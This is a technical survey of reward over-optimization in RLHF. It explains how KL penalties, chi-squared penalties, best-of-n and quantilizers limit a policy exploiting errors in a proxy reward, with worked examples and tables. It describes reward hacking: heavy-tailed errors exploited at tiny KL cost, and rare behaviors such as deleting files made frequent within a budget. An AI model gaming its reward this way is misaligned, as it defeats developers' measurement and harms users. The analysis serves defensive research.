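The sum in parentheses is the Jeffreys divergence. To derive the formula, we start from the optimal policy q, which satisfies r(y) = β · log(q(y)/p(y)) + β · log Z. The average of r is β · KL(q ‖ p) + β · log Z under q and −β · KL(p ‖ q) + β · log Z under p. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the formula. In the Great Wall example at β = 1, both divergences are 0.182 nats, so the proxy gain is 0.364.

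The formula needs no assumption about tails beyond a finite Z, but it contains the trained policy, which developers don't have before training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore rewrote it. Let w(y) = exp(r(y)/β)/Z be the factor by which training multiplies the probability of response y. Its average under the reference policy is 1, so for any quantity g(y),

E over y from q of g(y) − E over y from p of g(y) = covariance of g and w under p.

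Setting g to the proxy reward gives the proxy gain, and setting it to the true reward gives the true gain. At β = 1, the factor w is 1.02 for correction, 0.37 for evasion and 2.77 for agreement. Only corrections have a nonzero true reward, so the true gain is 0.6 · (1.02 − 1), or about 0.01. Agreement has an error of 2, so the added error is 0.1 · 2 · (2.77 − 1), or about 0.35.

Developers can estimate the covariance from the reference policy's responses alone. In the experiments, fewer than a thousand responses per prompt were usually enough, but small values of β needed more because a few high-reward responses then dominate the average. Forecasting the true gain this way would also require true rewards for the same responses, including the rare ones that training would favor most.

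### The cost of training on the proxy

With the same covariance, Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared a policy trained on the proxy with one trained on the true reward at the same β. The true reward lost by using the proxy is the covariance of the true reward with

w*(y) · ( 1 − exp(ε(y)/β) / E over y′ from q* of exp(ε(y′)/β) ),

where w* is the factor w for the true reward. In the Great Wall example, the loss is 0.08 at β = 2, 0.19 at β = 1, 0.48 at β = 0.5 and 0.96 at β = 0.2.

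They conclude that the loss grows as the errors get larger and as β falls. The example fits this pattern, but the formula doesn't imply it in general. If the proxy is twice the true reward, the errors are as large as the rewards, yet training on the proxy gives the policy that the true reward would give at half the β. That policy gets more true reward than the one trained on the true reward at the original β, so the loss is negative. The loss therefore depends on how the errors relate to the true reward as well as on their size.

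They also proved that the loss is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the true reward times the root-mean-square error, both under the reference policy. Developers could estimate both from labeled samples, but the constant can be large. For rewards between −B and B, the proof gives exp(2B/β)/β. In the Great Wall example, after shifting the rewards so that B = 1, the bound is 0.42 at β = 2, where the loss is 0.08. At β = 1 the bound is 2.3, although the true reward only ranges from 0 to 1. The average error on the reference policy's responses is therefore of little use for judging a policy trained with a weak penalty.

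The bound does support averaging several reward models. If their errors are independent and average to zero on every response, the loss shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption excludes systematic bias. Averaging would preserve any error the models share, such as the preference Fein and colleagues found for flatly stated answers.

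### Best-of-n, PPO and GRPO against the limit

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared best-of-n, PPO and GRPO with the optimal gain on two tasks. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. In the second, a 1-billion-parameter model summarized Reddit posts. They estimated the optimal gain from 10,000 responses per prompt, tried at least 13 settings each for PPO and GRPO on each task, and varied n from 1 to 10,000. The table gives each method's highest reward gain within the range of divergences studied.

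| Task | Estimated limit | Best-of-n | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 2.76 | 2.72 | 2.12 | 2.08 |
| Summarization | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.21 |

Part of the agreement between best-of-n and the limit comes from how the limit was estimated. A divergence estimated from 10,000 samples can't exceed ln 10,000, or 9.21 nats, and the safety curve ends at 9.14. Near that end, the estimated limit is close to the highest reward among the 10,000 samples, which is also what best-of-10,000 returns. The agreement at lower divergences is more informative, and theory makes it plausible. If rewards are normally distributed, best-of-n reaches 91% of the maximum gain for its divergence at n = 2 and 93% at n = 100. Balasundaram and Rameshwar derive a formula for the remaining per-step distance between best-of-n and the optimal policy as responses grow longer.

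Much of the KL divergence of PPO and GRPO came from changes that did not raise the learned reward they were optimizing. This doesn't make them safer, because those changes may have lowered the true reward, which the experiments did not measure.

### Is the square root wrong?

When rewards are normal with standard deviation σ, the reward gain equals the square-root bound. The KL divergence is σ²/(2β²) in both directions, so the Jeffreys divergence is σ²/β². Multiplying by β gives a gain of σ²/β, which is also the value of σ · √(2·KL). Monteiro Paes and colleagues say that their exact formula disproves the earlier belief that the gain scales with the square root of the KL divergence, and they describe the square-root bound as unachievable. The normal case shows that neither claim holds in general.

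The two formulas look different because β appears in only one of them. A larger divergence requires a smaller β, so the gain grows more slowly than the Jeffreys divergence. For normal rewards, the gain is exactly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence.

The square root can be a good approximation even when rewards are far from normal. In the Great Wall example, the proxy reward takes only three values, with a standard deviation of 0.6 under the reference policy. For the four rows of the earlier table, 0.6 · √(2·KL) predicts gains of 0.18, 0.36, 0.71 and 1.22, and the actual gains are 0.18, 0.36, 0.71 and 1.16. The approximation fails only when the policy almost always gives the highest-reward answer and has little left to gain.

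The exact formula shows that the square root does not hold for every reward distribution at every divergence. It can also tighten the limit on proxy error. With the error in place of the reward, the formula gives the most error that any policy at a given divergence can add, which is the "largest possible" column of the first table. At 0.69 nats, the most a policy can add is 0.95, while the bounded-error limit is 1.18. But this calculation requires the whole distribution of errors under the reference policy, including errors too rare to appear in any sample that people could label. The sub-Gaussian limit needs only one number, σ, in place of that distribution, but it fails if the rare errors are larger than σ allows.

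## When does a small KL divergence fail to limit the damage?

A KL budget limits added error only if large errors are rare enough among the reference policy's responses. If the errors have a heavy tail, even a tiny budget can allow any amount of added error.

The tail of the error's distribution is the probability P(error > x) that the error exceeds a large value x. A tail is heavy if it shrinks more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(sx) · P(error > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every positive s. Power laws such as P(error > x) = 1/x³ have heavy tails by this definition, while normal and exponential distributions have light ones.

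### Large errors for almost no KL

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while its KL divergence from the reference is arbitrarily close to zero. The same proof applies to the proxy's error if the error is heavy-tailed.

To build such a policy, pick a constant c and a large threshold t. Scale up the probabilities of all responses with errors above t until they total c/t, and scale down the rest to compensate. Each of the favored responses has an error of more than t, so for large t they raise the average by at least about c. The KL divergence is at most

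(c/t) · log( 1 / P(error > t) ).

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the required KL divergence falls toward zero as t rises. With normal errors of standard deviation 1, the logarithm is about t²/2 and the divergence grows without limit. With the exponential tail e^(−x), the logarithm equals t, so the divergence approaches c nats.

The table applies the construction to errors that exceed x with probability 1/x³ for x ≥ 1, using c = 1. The average error above any threshold t is 1.5t, so the added error approaches 1.5.

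| Threshold t | Reference probability above t | New probability above t | Added error | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1.34 | 0.367 |
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 1.48 | 0.082 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1.50 | 0.013 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10,000 | 1.50 | 0.002 |

These errors have a standard deviation of 0.87. With that value as σ, the sub-Gaussian limit on the added error would be only 0.14 at a KL divergence of 0.013 nats.

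A KL penalty fails in the same way as a cap. Since some policies have an enormous reward and almost no KL, the penalized objective has no maximum for any β. The formula for the optimal policy does not apply because Z, the reference policy's average of exp(r/β), is infinite. Even some light tails make Z infinite at small β. With the exponential tail e^(−x), Z is finite only if β is greater than 1.

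Kwa and colleagues call the result catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the true reward has a light tail, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy gets about the same true reward as that policy, however high its proxy reward. This also limits the harm. In the third row of the table, 999 responses in 1,000 have ordinary errors, so training has achieved almost nothing. It has done serious damage only if the remaining responses are extremely bad.

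The theorem extends to language models because one can reweight whole responses by their reward and then find token probabilities that reproduce the new distribution. A model with a limited context window has finitely many possible responses, so its rewards have a maximum and can't strictly be heavy-tailed. But a power law that holds up to an error of 10,000 would still allow almost everything in the table.

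### Light tails and independent errors

If the tail is light, any KL cap limits the average, and the limit shrinks to zero with the cap. Kwa and colleagues also give a more hopeful result. Suppose that the error and the true reward both have light tails and are independent, and that the true reward has no upper limit. Then the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as β falls toward zero. (This requires tails somewhat lighter than their definition does, since with an exponential tail the optimal policy stops existing at small β.)

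They found that the error's tail also matters for a different kind of optimization, which keeps only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold and then raises the threshold. If the errors are independent of the true reward and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of the remaining responses returns to the reference level as the threshold rises, because responses are most likely to pass by having one huge error. If the error's tail is light enough, large errors become so rare that the remaining responses must also have a high true reward.

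Simulations of best-of-n sampling were consistent with this. With normal errors, the true reward rose steadily up to n = 65,536. With most of the heavy-tailed errors tested, it rose at first but began to fall at an n of around 100 or 1,000, where the KL divergence is at most 3.6 or 5.9 nats, respectively. The errors' standard deviation in these cases was half that of the true reward, so the proxy would have looked accurate on ordinary samples.

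Independence is the weakest assumption. Kwa and colleagues say that it seems to fail in practice, and they show that a natural substitute, errors that average zero at every level of true reward, isn't enough. In their counterexample, the true reward is normal with standard deviation 1. Responses with true rewards between −1 and 1 have normal errors with standard deviation 2, and all others have no error. As the threshold rises, nearly all the survivors come from the middle group, so their average true reward can never exceed 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it is 1, because the better responses in that group need less error to pass.)

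Real reward models can be worse than this because their errors often favor bad answers. The Great Wall policy over-optimizes for this reason, even without a heavy tail.

### How heavy are the tails of real reward models?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model. They also had Llama 2 7B-chat write 16,000 short texts and scored these with Starling.

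They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and computed the Hill estimator, which estimates a power law's exponent from the largest values and should level off if the tail follows a power law. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's texts looked normally distributed, but Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The result on Llama's texts matters most because no developer would use random tokens as a reference policy.

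Sampling says little about the extreme tail, so they also ran a search algorithm, developed for finding adversarial prompts, to look for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.24, but its log-probability under Llama was −1,339.7. A policy that produces this sequence 1% of the time has a KL divergence of about

0.01 · (1,339.7 + ln 0.01) = 13.35 nats,

or 13.34 with the small correction for the other 99%. Its average reward rises by only 0.01 · (2.238 + 0.333) = 0.026, taking Llama's usual average as −0.333. (The paper's printed expressions contain sign errors, but its results match these.) With the same 13.35 nats, a policy could instead produce only the best 1.6 in a million of Llama's responses, which would raise the reward far more.

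This is good evidence that these reward models don't allow the exploitation at small KL divergence shown in the table, but it is incomplete. The search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs. A sample of 16,000 texts has almost an even chance of missing an error that occurs once in 22,000, yet a policy could produce that error every time with a KL divergence of 10 nats. Most importantly, the tests measured rewards rather than errors, which are the subject of the theorem about wasted optimization. Light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, because a heavy tail in the error could cancel one in the true reward.

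Kwa and colleagues also produced the failure deliberately. They used PPO to train a 1-billion-parameter model on a proxy reward with two parts: a reward model's score, which they treated as the true reward, and a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. A controller adjusted the KL penalty to target a divergence of 0.5. The proxy reward passed one billion, and the model's responses filled with "the".

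### Do bounded rewards solve the problem?

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, and that clipping the rewards would have prevented the result of their PPO experiment. Clipping is a problem when extreme outcomes matter, though. A trading agent with clipped rewards, for example, would receive the same reward for every loss beyond the clipping limit, however large.

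The clipping level also matters. In the table's example, clipping errors at 1,000 still lets a policy add an error of about 1 with a KL divergence of 0.013 nats. To make a small KL budget useful, developers would have to clip near the ordinary spread of rewards. Even then, the limit for bounded errors rules nothing out once the KL divergence exceeds 2 nats.

Kwa and colleagues also note that their low-KL policies are only one family of high-scoring policies, so training may not find them. With a plain KL penalty, they expect both the proxy reward and the KL divergence to grow, which could still raise the true reward. They worry more about KL caps and controllers that hold the KL near a target, because making rare exploits more extreme may then raise the proxy faster than improving ordinary answers does.

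### A small average error is not enough

A reward model's high measured accuracy does not rule out large errors in the tail, which a policy can reach with a small KL divergence. Suppose the proxy is exact except on one response, which the reference policy produces once in a million times and the proxy overrates by 1. The mean squared error is then one in a million, and the root-mean-square (RMS) error is 0.001. Yet a policy that always produces this response has an average error of 1, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is only ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats.

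A limit based on the RMS error needs a different divergence. Let w(y) = q(y)/p(y) be the factor by which training multiplies the probability of response y. The trained policy's average error equals the average of w · ε under the reference policy, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E over y from q of ε(y) ≤ √( E over y from p of w(y)² ) · √( E over y from p of ε(y)² ).

The average of w² is 1 + χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the reference policy's average of (w − 1)². Therefore

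average error ≤ √(1 + χ²) · RMS error.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) uses this inequality in a generalization bound for RLHF and calls the first factor the coverage coefficient. The coefficient is large when the trained policy favors responses that the reward model's training data rarely cover.

The table shows how nearly exact the inequality is in the one-in-a-million example.

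| How often the policy gives the overrated response | KL (nats) | χ² | Average error | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 100 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 10% | 1.06 | 10,000 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Always | 13.8 | 999,999 | 1 | 1 |

A KL cap of about 1 nat therefore allows an average error 100 times the RMS error. A cap of 1 on χ² would limit the average error to at most 0.0014.

Applying the same argument to w − 1 and ε − m, where m is the reference policy's average error, gives

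added error ≤ standard deviation of the errors · √χ².

The chi-squared limit holds even for heavy-tailed errors, as long as their variance is finite. In the earlier heavy-tailed table, χ² rises from about 10 to 10,000 as the KL falls from 0.367 to 0.002. In the Great Wall example at 0.69 nats, training added 0.87, compared with a chi-squared limit of 0.89 and a limit for bounded errors of 1.18.

However, χ² is very large at the KL divergences common in training. Since 1 + χ² is at least e^KL, a policy at 10 nats has a coverage coefficient, √(1 + χ²), of at least 148. With an RMS error of 0.01, the inequality's upper bound on the average error is then at least 1.48.

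### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty is too weak, and they propose penalizing χ² divergence as well. Their method, χPO, modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on people's choices between answers without a separate reward model. DPO inverts the formula for the optimal RLHF policy and treats β · log(q/p) as the reward. χPO replaces log(q/p) with q/p + log(q/p), which corresponds to penalizing both divergences.

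The difference is largest for rare responses. If rewards range from 0 to R, the KL penalty lets training multiply a response's probability by up to about exp(R/β). With χPO, the factor is at most about 1 + R/β. In the one-in-a-million example, suppose β = 0.05 and every response has the same true reward. The optimal policy then gives the overrated response 99.8% of the time under a KL penalty, and about 11 times in a million under a pure chi-squared penalty.

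The guarantee follows from the chi-squared inequality. If the reward model's RMS error under the reference policy is e, it can overrate a policy by about e · √(1 + χ²), while the penalty subtracts β · (1 + χ²). The overrating exceeds the penalty by at most e²/(4β), whichever policy training produces. To do nearly as well as some target policy, χPO therefore needs a number of comparisons proportional to that policy's 1 + χ². For methods such as DPO, the number needed depends on the worst-covered policy that the model could represent.

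Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a reference policy that gives a safe answer, worth 0.5, half the time. It gives two other answers with probability 1/(2n) each, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and the rest of its answers are worth 0. A dataset of n comparisons may well contain neither rare answer, so the learned reward could swap their values. With β near 1/√n, χPO does only about 1/√n worse than the safe answer. DPO often picks the bad rare answer unless β is above 1/(2 log n), and with a penalty that strong it improves too little on the reference policy.

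They also compared the methods on summarizing Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o judged how often each method's summaries beat a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

In the first row, which uses the standard DPO setting, the difference is within the noise. χPO does better when β is badly chosen or training runs too long. Part of this advantage is expected, because the extra term makes the penalty stronger at the same β, and χPO's policies did stay closer to the reference.

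A chi-squared penalty limits rare good responses as much as rare overrated ones. If the one-in-a-million response were truly excellent, the optimal policy would still produce it only 11 times in a million. The best β depends on how well the reference policy covers the target, which developers don't know. Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose β from data.

Their theorem also assumes that raters' choices follow the true reward apart from random noise. If raters consistently prefer agreement, this assumption implies that the true reward favors agreement too. The chi-squared inequality doesn't require this assumption, but its RMS error must then include the raters' bias.

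### Actions and visited states

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the chi-squared divergence to guarantee an improvement in the true reward. They assume that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation ρ under the reference policy. Measure each reward in standard deviations from its reference average. The proxy is then ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward. The remainder has a standard deviation of 1, so its average can rise by at most √χ². Rearranging gives

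true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · ( proxy gain − √( (1 − ρ²) · χ² ) ).

In the Great Wall example, the correlation is only 0.41, but the bound still proves that moderate training helps. In ordinary units, it guarantees a true gain of at least 0.025 at β = 2, where the actual gain is 0.034. At β = 0.5, where the true reward has fallen, it does not guarantee a gain. The KL-based certificate never guaranteed a gain in this example. To use the chi-squared bound, however, developers need to estimate ρ, which requires true rewards for a sample of the reference policy's responses.

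Laidlaw and colleagues also argue for comparing the distributions of states that the trained and reference policies visit. RLHF compares the policies' actions in each state, but in a long task, small changes in action can lead to very different states. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A trained policy gave only slightly less insulin than the reference at each step, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

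A small divergence at each step can add up over an episode. Suppose the reference policy gives the smaller of two doses half the time and the trained policy gives it 55% of the time. The divergence is only 0.005 nats per dose. After 1,000 doses, the patient has received about 50 more small doses than the reference average, a difference of over three standard deviations, and the total divergence is 5 nats. A penalty on the average divergence per step would count only 0.005 nats, whereas a budget for the whole episode would count all 5.

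Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalize divergence between occupancy measures, which describe how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. They prove that, in general, almost no penalty on action distributions alone can guarantee a true improvement. The two approaches are equivalent when a chatbot gives a single response, but they differ when it holds long conversations or uses tools.

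The table gives the median true reward over five runs for three of the paper's five environments, with the best coefficient for each penalty. For the chatbot, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward.

| Penalty | Glucose (thousands) | Pandemic control | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, no training | −72.6 | −12.26 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −599.0 | −29.57 | 9.16 |
| KL, actions | −73.4 | −12.20 | 16.81 |
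| χ², actions | −74.8 | −12.29 | 16.94 |
| KL, states and actions | −48.9 | −11.73 | Same as actions |
| χ², states and actions | −47.6 | −11.17 | Same as actions |

In the glucose task, nearly all of the improvement came from including states in the divergence. In pandemic control, including states and then switching from KL to χ² each helped by a similar amount, but χ² on actions alone did not help. The chatbot's small gain from χ² is within the variation between runs. Choosing the best coefficient required the true reward, which developers wouldn't have. The occupancy divergence has no simple formula, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to estimate it.

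Measuring states doesn't remove the heavy-tail problem. Kwa and colleagues note that a KL penalty on visited states has the same weakness.

### Training against the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same correlation but train the policy for the worst true reward consistent with it. With both rewards in standard deviations, and g for the proxy gain, the worst possible true gain is

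ρ · g − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − g²).

The bound of Laidlaw and colleagues subtracts a penalty for all of χ², whereas the new bound penalizes only the part that the proxy gain doesn't account for. For ρ = 0.8, χ² = 1 and g = 1, this raises the guaranteed gain from 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations. In the Great Wall example at β = 2, the new bound equals the actual gain, 0.034.

Both bounds become positive at the same proxy gain, √((1 − ρ²) · χ²), so the new one certifies no policy that the old one rejects, but it gives training a more accurate target. Liu and colleagues report better worst-case rewards than the earlier method in five environments, as expected from training for the worst case. They also report higher average rewards across a wide range of correlations.

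In this approach, developers choose the assumed correlation ρ, with lower values giving more caution. If the real correlation is lower than the chosen value, the guarantee no longer holds. The correlation also gives no information about states that the reference policy never visits, where the reward could be arbitrarily low.

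## How many nats make a rare behavior near-certain?

In the one-in-a-million example, 13.8 nats were enough for a policy to give the overrated response every time. That number depends only on how often the reference policy gives the response, not on the response's reward or the training method. The same calculation works for any behavior that many different responses can show, such as agreeing with a false belief or deleting a user's files.

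### The cost of certainty

Let A be the set of responses that show the behavior, and let a be their total probability under the reference policy p. To make the behavior certain, drop every response outside A and divide the probabilities of the rest by a, so that they sum to one again. Statisticians call this conditioning on A. Every remaining response is now 1/a times as likely as before, so the log ratio is log(1/a) for all of them, and

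KL(conditioned ‖ reference) = log(1/a).

No policy makes A certain for less. Let q be any policy that gives only responses in A, and write p_A for the conditioned policy. Inside A, p(y) = a · p_A(y), so

KL(q ‖ p) = log(1/a) + KL(q ‖ p_A).

The last term is never negative, and it is zero only when q is the conditioned policy.

A KL budget of B nats can make certain any behavior whose probability under the reference policy is at least e^(−B). *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) uses this conversion to assess a budget of 10 nats. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,026, 10 nats is enough to make certain anything the reference policy does once in 22,000 conversations.

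### Anything short of certainty

Suppose a policy shows the behavior with probability b instead of a. The cheapest way to do this is to multiply the probability of every response in A by b/a and of every other response by (1−b)/(1−a). The divergence is then

b · log(b/a) + (1−b) · log( (1−b)/(1−a) ),

and by the data-processing inequality no policy with the same b has a smaller one. The table gives the cost in nats for four reference probabilities.

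| New probability | From 1 in 1,000 | From 1 in a million | From 10⁻¹² | From 10⁻³⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| 10% | 0.37 | 1.06 | 2.44 | 6.58 |
| 50% | 2.76 | 6.21 | 13.12 | 33.85 |
| Certain | 6.91 | 13.82 | 27.63 | 69.08 |

For rare behaviors, the required KL divergence is b · log(1/a) minus at most 0.69 nats, so it is roughly proportional to b, how often the policy shows the behavior.

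The last column shows what a budget can exclude. A system that had given a billion responses a second since the Big Bang would probably never have shown a behavior of probability 10⁻³⁰. A 10-nat budget keeps a policy from showing it every time, but still allows it in up to 15% of responses, and even a 1-nat budget allows it in up to 1.6%. If one occurrence in a hundred would be a disaster, the figure that matters is how often the budget allows the behavior, not how many nats would make it near-certain.

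A KL budget protects against a bad behavior only to the extent that the behavior is improbable under the reference policy, and this protection grows only with the logarithm of the behavior's rarity. If a behavior is a million times rarer under the reference policy, making it certain takes 13.8 more nats, but raising its probability to 1% takes only 0.14 more. For a 10-nat budget to keep a behavior below 1%, its reference probability would have to be below about 10⁻⁴³⁷.

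Developers can't establish such probabilities by sampling. Even if a million test responses contain no case of the behavior, its probability could still be three in a million, and 12.7 nats would be enough to make it certain. The extremely low probability of any particular long response doesn't help either. The token sequence that Kwa and colleagues found by search would take 1,340 nats to make certain, but a behavior includes every wording that expresses it, and their probabilities add up.

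A large enough finite KL budget permits any behavior except those with probability zero under the reference policy. Cohen and colleagues consider this exception an advantage of KL divergence over total variation distance. A cap of 0.01 on total variation would let a policy do anything 1% of the time, including things the reference policy never does.

### Fifty nats at one token

A divergence of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 50 nats over a 1,000-token response. By the chain rule, the total doesn't depend on where in the response the divergence occurs. A policy could copy the reference policy exactly for 400 tokens, then always pick a token with a reference probability of e^(−50), or about 2 in 10²², and copy the reference policy again for the rest.

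Copying the reference policy after the decisive token adds no divergence, even if the response is now very different from what the reference policy would normally write. Suppose that token begins a command that deletes files. The reference policy almost never starts such a command, but once one has begun, it may well complete it. Cohen and colleagues describe policies whose divergence comes mostly from an initial switch to a simple behavior, with very little added after that. They also saw this pattern in language models trained with budgets of 10 and 20 nats. They advise developers to consider total divergence rather than divergence per token. If the total stays fixed while the text gets longer, the per-token figure falls, but more of the text comes after the switch.

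Interaction complicates the total divergence, because the policy's later choices depend on how users or tools respond. Cohen and colleagues count only the divergence in the policy's own actions and take the largest total over all possible sequences of observations, so their cap holds whatever the policy observes.

Capping the divergence at each token would prevent one large deviation from the reference, but not many small ones. Suppose a response can turn bad at any of 1,000 tokens, with a reference probability of one in a million each time. A cap of 0.05 nats per token lets the policy raise each of these probabilities to 0.64%. Over 1,000 tokens, the response then turns bad 99.8% of the time, with a total divergence of about 8 nats.

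If the cap on KL divergence grows with the length of the text, a policy can make rarer behaviors certain in longer texts. Balasundaram and Rameshwar, for example, allow mδ nats for m steps. At δ = 0.05, the cap is 50 nats for 1,000 steps, which is enough to make a behavior certain if its probability under the reference policy is at least e^(−50). For 2,000 steps, the cap is 100 nats and that probability can be as low as e^(−100).

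### Best-of-n and the limit of n

Best-of-n sampling can return a response that shows behavior A only if at least one of the n draws shows it. If each draw shows A with probability a, the chance of this is at most n · a. Best-of-n therefore makes no behavior more than n times as likely, whatever the proxy reward. With n = 100, a one-in-a-million behavior stays below one in 10,000. The KL divergence of best-of-100 is at most 3.6 nats, but other policies with a divergence of 3.6 nats can show the same behavior 31% of the time.

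We can derive the KL divergence by replacing each response with its percentile u, the fraction of reference responses with a lower proxy reward. If rewards are continuously distributed, u is uniform between 0 and 1 under the reference policy.

1. The best of n draws falls below u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ. Its density is the derivative, n · uⁿ⁻¹.
2. The uniform density is 1, so n · uⁿ⁻¹ is also the factor by which best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response at percentile u. It reaches its maximum of n at the very top.
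3. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor under best-of-n, which is log n + (n−1) · E[log u].
4. Under the density n · uⁿ⁻¹, the average of log u is −1/n. This gives

KL(best-of-n ‖ reference) = log n − (n−1)/n.

Mroueh proves the result with exponential random variables instead of percentiles. If a model has finitely many possible responses, the formula is an upper bound.

Many earlier papers had treated the formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, disproved this with a model that has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n's divergence from this model never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 3.6 at n = 100 and keeps growing. The true divergence levels off because, as n grows, best-of-n approaches a policy that always gives the top-scoring response,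 and that policy's divergence is the log of one over the response's reference probability. In the Great Wall example, best-of-10 agrees with the user 65% of the time at 1.03 nats, compared with 1.40 from the formula, and the divergence cannot exceed 2.30 nats for any n.

Beirami and colleagues also prove that the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n−1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. If no response is more likely than one in a billion, the overstatement at n = 100 is at most 0.00002 nats. The overstatement can be large for short answers, so they propose an estimate based on the reference probability of the response that best-of-n selects. They conjecture that the average of this estimate never falls below the true divergence, which held in tens of thousands of random numerical tests.

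Best-of-n can raise a response's probability by at most a factor of n, which also tightens the bounds on proxy error. Mroueh shows that the chi-squared divergence of best-of-n is at most (n−1)²/(2n−1), or 49 for n = 100. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality from the previous section then limits the average proxy error to 7.1 times the root-mean-square error under the reference policy. A policy that has the same KL divergence as best-of-100 but gives the overrated one-in-a-million response 31% of the time has an average error about 300 times the root-mean-square error.

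This protection, like that of a chi-squared penalty, is a disadvantage when the rare response is truly excellent. If the proxy reward is concentrated on one very rare response, best-of-100 would almost never draw it, whereas the policy that is optimal for the same KL cap would give it often. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-n gets nearly the highest proxy reward possible for its divergence, and Yang and colleagues prove a related result for long sequences, assuming independent tokens and a linear reward. But these results don't carry over to a proxy reward concentrated on one very rare response.

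The factor also compounds when best-of-n is applied to successive blocks of a response instead of the whole, as some developers do. Beirami and colleagues report that this generally achieves similar reward at a given divergence with an n ten times smaller. But each block can multiply a behavior's probability by n, so ten blocks with n = 4 allow a total factor of 4^10, or about a million.

### Quantilizers

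Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defined a type of agent that limits how much more likely any response can become than under the reference policy. Her quantilizer (2016; announced in MIRI's *New paper*, 2015) ranks the reference policy's responses by proxy reward and samples at random from the top fraction f. This is conditioning again, so apart from ties at the threshold, every response in that fraction becomes 1/f times as likely and the KL divergence is log(1/f), which is 2.3 nats for f = 0.1.

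The guarantee follows directly. Let c(y) be any cost that is never negative. Since no response becomes more than 1/f times as likely,

E over y from q of c(y) ≤ (1/f) · E over y from p of c(y).

The average cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is therefore at most 10 times that of the reference policy, and the average cost of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times that. Developers need to know only that the reference policy's average cost is low, not what the cost function is.

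A KL cap sets no fixed limit on the ratio of a policy's average cost to the reference policy's. Suppose one response in a million costs 1,000,000 and all others cost nothing, so the reference policy's average cost is 1. The 0.1-quantilizer's average cost is at most 10, but another policy with the same 2.3 nats can give the costly response 20% of the time, for an average cost of about 200,000. The ratio would be larger still if the response were rarer and its cost proportionally higher. As the response's reference probability *a* shrinks, the highest probability that a fixed KL budget allows shrinks only like 1/log(1/*a*), so the ratio of the two probabilities has no upper limit.

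Taylor also proved that the quantilizer is optimal among policies with this guarantee. The guarantee must hold even for a cost function that is zero except on one response, so no response can become more than 1/f times as likely. The quantilizer is the best policy under that limit because it gives the top-scoring responses as much probability as the limit allows. For example, best-of-10 and a 0.1-quantilizer both make any response at most 10 times as likely, but the average response is at about the 91st percentile of proxy reward for best-of-10 and the 95th for the quantilizer.

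Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, extended the guarantee to proxies that can err in both directions. If the reference policy's average proxy error is at most k, and the proxy never underrates a response by more than c, the quantilizer's average error is at most

k/f + c · (1−f)/f.

The proof adds c to every error so that none is negative, then applies the cost guarantee. The guarantee no longer holds if the proxy can underrate responses without limit. The reference policy's average error may then be low only because huge underestimates cancel huge overestimates, and the quantilizer is more likely to pick the overestimates. Carey shows that in this case only imitating the reference policy has any guarantee.

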